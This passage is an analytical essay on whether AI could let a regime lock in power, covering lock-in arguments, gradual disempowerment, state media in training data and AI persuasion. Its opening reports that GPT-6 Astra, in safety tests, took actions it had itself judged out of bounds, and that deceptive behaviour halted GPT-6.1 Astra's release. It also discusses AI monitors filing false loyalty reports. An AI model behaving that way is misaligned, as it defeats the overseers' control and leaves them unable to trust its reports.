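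The earlier GPT-6 Astra had this problem too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards and found that it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI has written that it does not believe the industry has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

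A ruler might forgive an overzealous AI enforcer, but false reports would be more dangerous to him because he relies on AIs to tell him whether other AIs are still loyal. Adding more copies of the same model would not solve this. If three AIs each have a 1% chance of failure, a majority vote cuts that chance to 0.03% only if they fail independently. Copies of one model share any faults from its training, and if they all fail together, the chance is still 1%.

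On the other hand, OpenAI found these faults by testing the model before release, and Finnveden and colleagues rely on the same kind of testing. They also think a dominant regime would have an easier task than an AI company, because it would need only human-level AI and, without competitors, could use very slow and expensive methods of checking. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that nobody can yet build what the argument requires, but weak evidence about what a regime could build with decades of work.

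If alignment fails, people would not necessarily be freer. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems will probably end up in control. 80,000 Hours adds that some people may hold back from using AI to seize power for fear that it might turn on them. That fear would not deter people who trusted their AI too much.

### Rivals and surprises

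Loyal AI would not save a regime from a stronger neighbour. MacAskill expects AI to make one country or coalition far more powerful than all the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, explains why with a model of two economies on the same growth path, one a time step ahead of the other. If growth is exponential, so that an economy's size at time *t* is *e*^*t*, the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If the growth rate itself rises, so that size is *e*^(*t*²), the leader is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2.

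This result depends on growth accelerating for long enough and on the follower staying a step behind. 80,000 Hours points out that AI may speed up AI research only a little, which would let rivals catch up, and that most powerful people today have a strong interest in stopping anyone from gaining that much power.

MacAskill replies that lock-in does not require a single winner. If defence became much easier than attack, several regimes could each hold their territory indefinitely. Caplan's dilemma would then partly remain, because people in one country could still see how others lived. But it would no longer threaten a regime whose officials were AIs with fixed goals, because no comparison with other countries could turn them against it.

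Unforeseen change is harder to rule out. MacAskill expects inventions to become rarer and eventually run out, and better forecasting to prevent many mistakes before then. Yet he and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. A new regime would therefore face the greatest upheaval at the start, when its controls were least developed. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about hacking, because an attack that a decentralised world could absorb might cause worldwide damage in a centralised one. A regime run by copies of one AI would be especially vulnerable, since all the copies would share the same flaws.

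### Do the effects wash out?

Some people object that the effects of anything we do now will eventually disappear, though they often make an exception for human extinction. The evidence on past coercive orders gives this objection some support, since researchers struggle to show that even slavery or forced labour still has effects after a few centuries.

MacAskill replies first that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here and what they value, and the objectors say nobody can predict long-run effects of that kind.

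He also argues that past upheaval does not show that upheaval will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always ends up in one slot. The comparison supports his argument only if something is slowing history down as friction slows the wheel. The causes he suggests are mostly the changes in the table, so this argument is no stronger than the case that AI could keep its goals.

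His third reply is that a regime can secure its future in stages. A world government that is safe for 10 years could use them to make itself safe for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in each period. If every period lasts ten years, it has a 35% chance of surviving for a century. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it has the same chance of surviving for about 10,000 years. It will still almost certainly fall eventually unless the risk also shrinks. If the risk halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The reply therefore works only if each new set of controls is more reliable than the last, and a regime that kept replacing its AI with more capable versions could not take that for granted after GPT-6.1 Astra.

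MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something like this. The liberal values in their Constitution have lasted more than 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", and they may last far longer if the country leads the way to superintelligent AI. But the same Constitution required free states to return escaped slaves, and that part of the founders' order ended in a civil war after fewer than 80 years.

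## Whether people would accept power held through AI

A ruler who could choose what his subjects value would not need to win them over. Nobody can do that yet, so a more immediate question is how people whose values no ruler has chosen, and their children, might come to treat power held through AI as normal. The first captives in Virginia knew that someone had taken their freedom, but power held through AI could begin without a conquest, because people may hand over authority gradually, for reasons that seem good to them.

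### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, this dependence would shrink even if nobody abolished elections or banned strikes.

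The closest precedent for power held through AI is the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources and needs little tax from its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might do the same.

Each step toward power held through AI can look reasonable. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses faster and better, and competitors that keep people in charge lose business. A police force adopts AI and crime falls. Incomes may rise throughout, even as people lose influence over what the economy produces. Some remedies could make the problem worse. If the government shares out AI's profits among people who have lost their wages, they depend on it for income when it no longer depends on them.

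A pledge like those that ended footbinding might not stop firms from handing their decisions to AI. Suppose each firm earns 10 if all firms keep people in charge, and 6 if all hand over to AI, because customers without wages buy less. A firm that hands over alone earns 13, and one that holds out alone earns 2. Each firm earns more by handing over whatever the others do, so each would have a reason to break the pledge. Chinese families had no such reason once enough others had joined. The firms would need a law to hold them to the pledge, and a government afraid of falling behind other countries might not pass one.

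The argument has no data of its own, and the precedent is imperfect. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Pensioners do little of the work a state needs, but governments court them because they vote, so votes can evidently protect people the state could do without. But a government that cancelled elections today would still need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and the pensioners' working children, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that needs none of them.

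Even if people did lose influence, they would not necessarily approve. The first generation would know what it had given up and might resent it. Berger and Luckmann's account suggests how that could change in the next generation. Parents might let an AI decide welfare claims because the waiting list was too long, while their children would know only that an AI decides them, not why. La Boétie's first generation submits to force and can tell its children about it, but if nobody used force, parents might have no such story to pass on.

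### When models learn from the people they teach

In MacNeil and Sherif's dark-room experiment, false norms faded because newcomers could look at the light for themselves. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop that could sustain a false belief even if everyone kept checking the evidence. They use "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden and colleagues, to mean that a belief has become dominant and cannot be dislodged.

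Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from what people write. People then learn from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write next. If neither side allows for this, both count the same evidence more than once. In the mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate a quantity. The people keep measuring it, tell the AI what they think and hear its summary of everyone's views. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if:

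(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the left side is 1.21. The total weight of an early error grows by 21% each time it travels from the people to the AI and back, reaching 6.7 times its original size after ten round trips. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they cannot offset the growing error. If both weights are 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so errors fade and the group finds the right answer.

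The result requires people never to realise that the AI is repeating what they told it. It also assumes that they never talk to one another and that the AI has no other source of information. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking would work against the loop, as would abilities that AI acquires without human data.

They also simulated it, with one language model playing 100 people whose opinions came from an internet debating forum and another copy playing an expert whose views came only from those 100. After each consultation, the simulated people revised their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme, and the result held across eight runs. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and a language model that follows such an instruction may be easier to sway than a person.

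Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages were. Variety fell among users of the more advanced model, GPT-4, but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, though only two of the results were statistically significant. The six measures describe the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. What people type into a chatbot is also only a loose guide to what they believe.

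The loop would matter most for Kuran's claim that children learn from what their elders say aloud. When people pretend in writing to support a government, models can learn from that writing without any sign that the writers were pretending.

### What governments put into the models

Some of that record comes from governments themselves. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public collection of 189 million Chinese-language web documents that developers use for training. About 3.1 million of them, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or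 news site, so most of the official wording had spread elsewhere.

Researchers gave an openly available model extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

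Commercial models show a pattern that fits this. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each answer came from. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, and about 50% of the time when the question was not about China. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The researchers report that their main results also hold for newer models.

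None of these studies is decisive by itself, as the researchers acknowledge. People writing in Chinese might praise China more than people writing in English even without a propaganda department. The training experiment is the best evidence against that explanation, because scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted articles on the same topics and from the same dates. But companies may train their models differently.

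Small languages are probably more exposed to state-media bias. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports that state media makes up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Uyghurs who disagree with the state have few safe places to publish in China. This is the first of Trouillot's silences, in which some people leave records and others cannot. A model trained on those records could pass the silence on to people who never read a state newspaper. They would also have more trouble spotting the bias, since a chatbot's answer usually does not name the newspaper.

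Judging whether AI makes people more accepting of a government requires comparing its answers with what those people would otherwise have read, rather than with its answers in English. An answer in Chinese can be more favorable to the Communist Party than the English version and still be more critical than a Chinese school textbook. The original model in the training experiment called China an autocracy when answering in Chinese.

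### Persuasion that wears off

AI can change people's minds, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic, the AI moved their ratings by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, moved them by about 8 points, and professional canvassers by about 7.

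The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 at human speed. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was giving false information.

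Most of the effect had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If about 15% of an effect survives for ten months and the effects of separate conversations add up, someone who had one such conversation every ten months would be only about 2 points from their original view just before each new one. An occasional campaign would therefore have little lasting effect. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and these experiments didn't test the effect of daily conversations.

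This evidence bears more on teaching and propaganda than on naturalisation. The participants knew that people disagreed about the policies they discussed, and they were in a country where they could read the other side. A company or government that controls a popular model could have a subtler effect by deciding which positions the model will not argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this as a source of power for AI suppliers. If enough people came to rely on such models for arguments, an argument the models left out could become what Kuran calls unthought.

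### Approval of being watched

Many people already say they support some uses of AI and digital records for control. For *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people in China online about social credit systems, which rate people or firms on their conduct and may reward or penalise them for it. About 80% of respondents approved of the systems and about 1% disapproved. Support was strongest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated city dwellers, which fits Brandt's finding that people who do well under a system usually defend it more.

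The 80% figure may overstate approval of social credit. In Carter, Carter and Schick's list experiments, support for the Communist Party was some 20 to 40 points lower than when people were asked directly. If people exaggerated their approval of social credit as much, the true figure would be around 40% to 60%. This estimate is rough, since criticising a rating scheme is presumably safer than criticising the Party.

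Ignorance may explain more of the approval than fear does. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 college students in three Chinese regions. Students who learned how the state could use the systems for repression supported them less. If they had approved mainly out of fear, a reminder of repression should have made them claim to approve more, as people in Shanghai did after the purge of 2006. Many of the students were apparently sincere but did not know what they were approving. Their support resembles the indifference to foreign news that Chen and Yang found in Beijing, in that a little information changed both.

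Many people in democracies also accept facial recognition. In a 2021 comparison of four countries by Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel, acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. Fear of the state is a poor explanation for why so many British people accept the technology. They may think it catches criminals, or may never have considered what else it could do.

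People may also overlook coercion when many people share the work of carrying it out. In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in Britain, and a policing platform in China. They found features that help authoritarian control in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ between the two. For example, officials reused administrative records for policing, and staff ignored rules that required a human check. Where several organisations ran parts of a system, it was hard to hold anyone responsible for the whole. Virginia's constables similarly divided the work of returning runaways.

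Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or control of information, so their comparison cannot show how common these features are in government AI generally. They also did not study what people living under the systems thought of them. Drivers may still notice number-plate readers, even though these are easier to ignore than slave patrols.

### How AI could help people object

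AI could also make power easier to question. Unlike the Beijing students, who had to look for foreign news, someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay might come across a foreign view by chance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. AI can also expose surveillance. In 2017, journalists at BuzzFeed News trained an algorithm on the flight paths of known government spy planes in the United States and used it to find others.

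It is less clear that AI would help people discover how many others share their doubts. A model trained on what Saudis said in public would probably have underestimated men's support for women's right to work, as the married men in Riyadh did. A government that could read chatbot logs would learn things that masters never overheard in the slave quarters, because people might treat chatbots as a safe place for their hidden transcript.

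*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institutions around it. For example, Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city dropped it after a pilot showed that it was biased, and still had caseworkers who could do the job. Dropping the system would have been much harder if the city had dismissed its caseworkers 20 years earlier, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

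Even people who could not go back might not accept their position. Many slaves in Virginia ran away even though they depended on their owners for food and shelter. Automated enforcement might also replace conviction, as the Kuba Kingdom's courts and police may have done, so that people obey the rules without believing in them. If they saw no way to change the system, they would be resigned to it, like the Greeks Bernard Williams describes.

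None of these studies of people follows anyone for more than about a year, so they can't show what a second generation would think. A child born when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, is not yet four. Researchers could compare children who grow up under automated officials with older people in the same place, and with children elsewhere who still deal with human officials. Economists used a similar comparison to study East Germans. What parents tell their children would matter too, because today's adults can still describe arguing with a human official.

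Those children would have one advantage over the children in Berger and Luckmann's story, who knew the founders' reasons only by hearsay. Governments and companies are writing down why they adopt these systems, in contracts, council minutes and press releases. A child could ask a model to find and explain the documents, if whoever controlled the model allowed it to answer.
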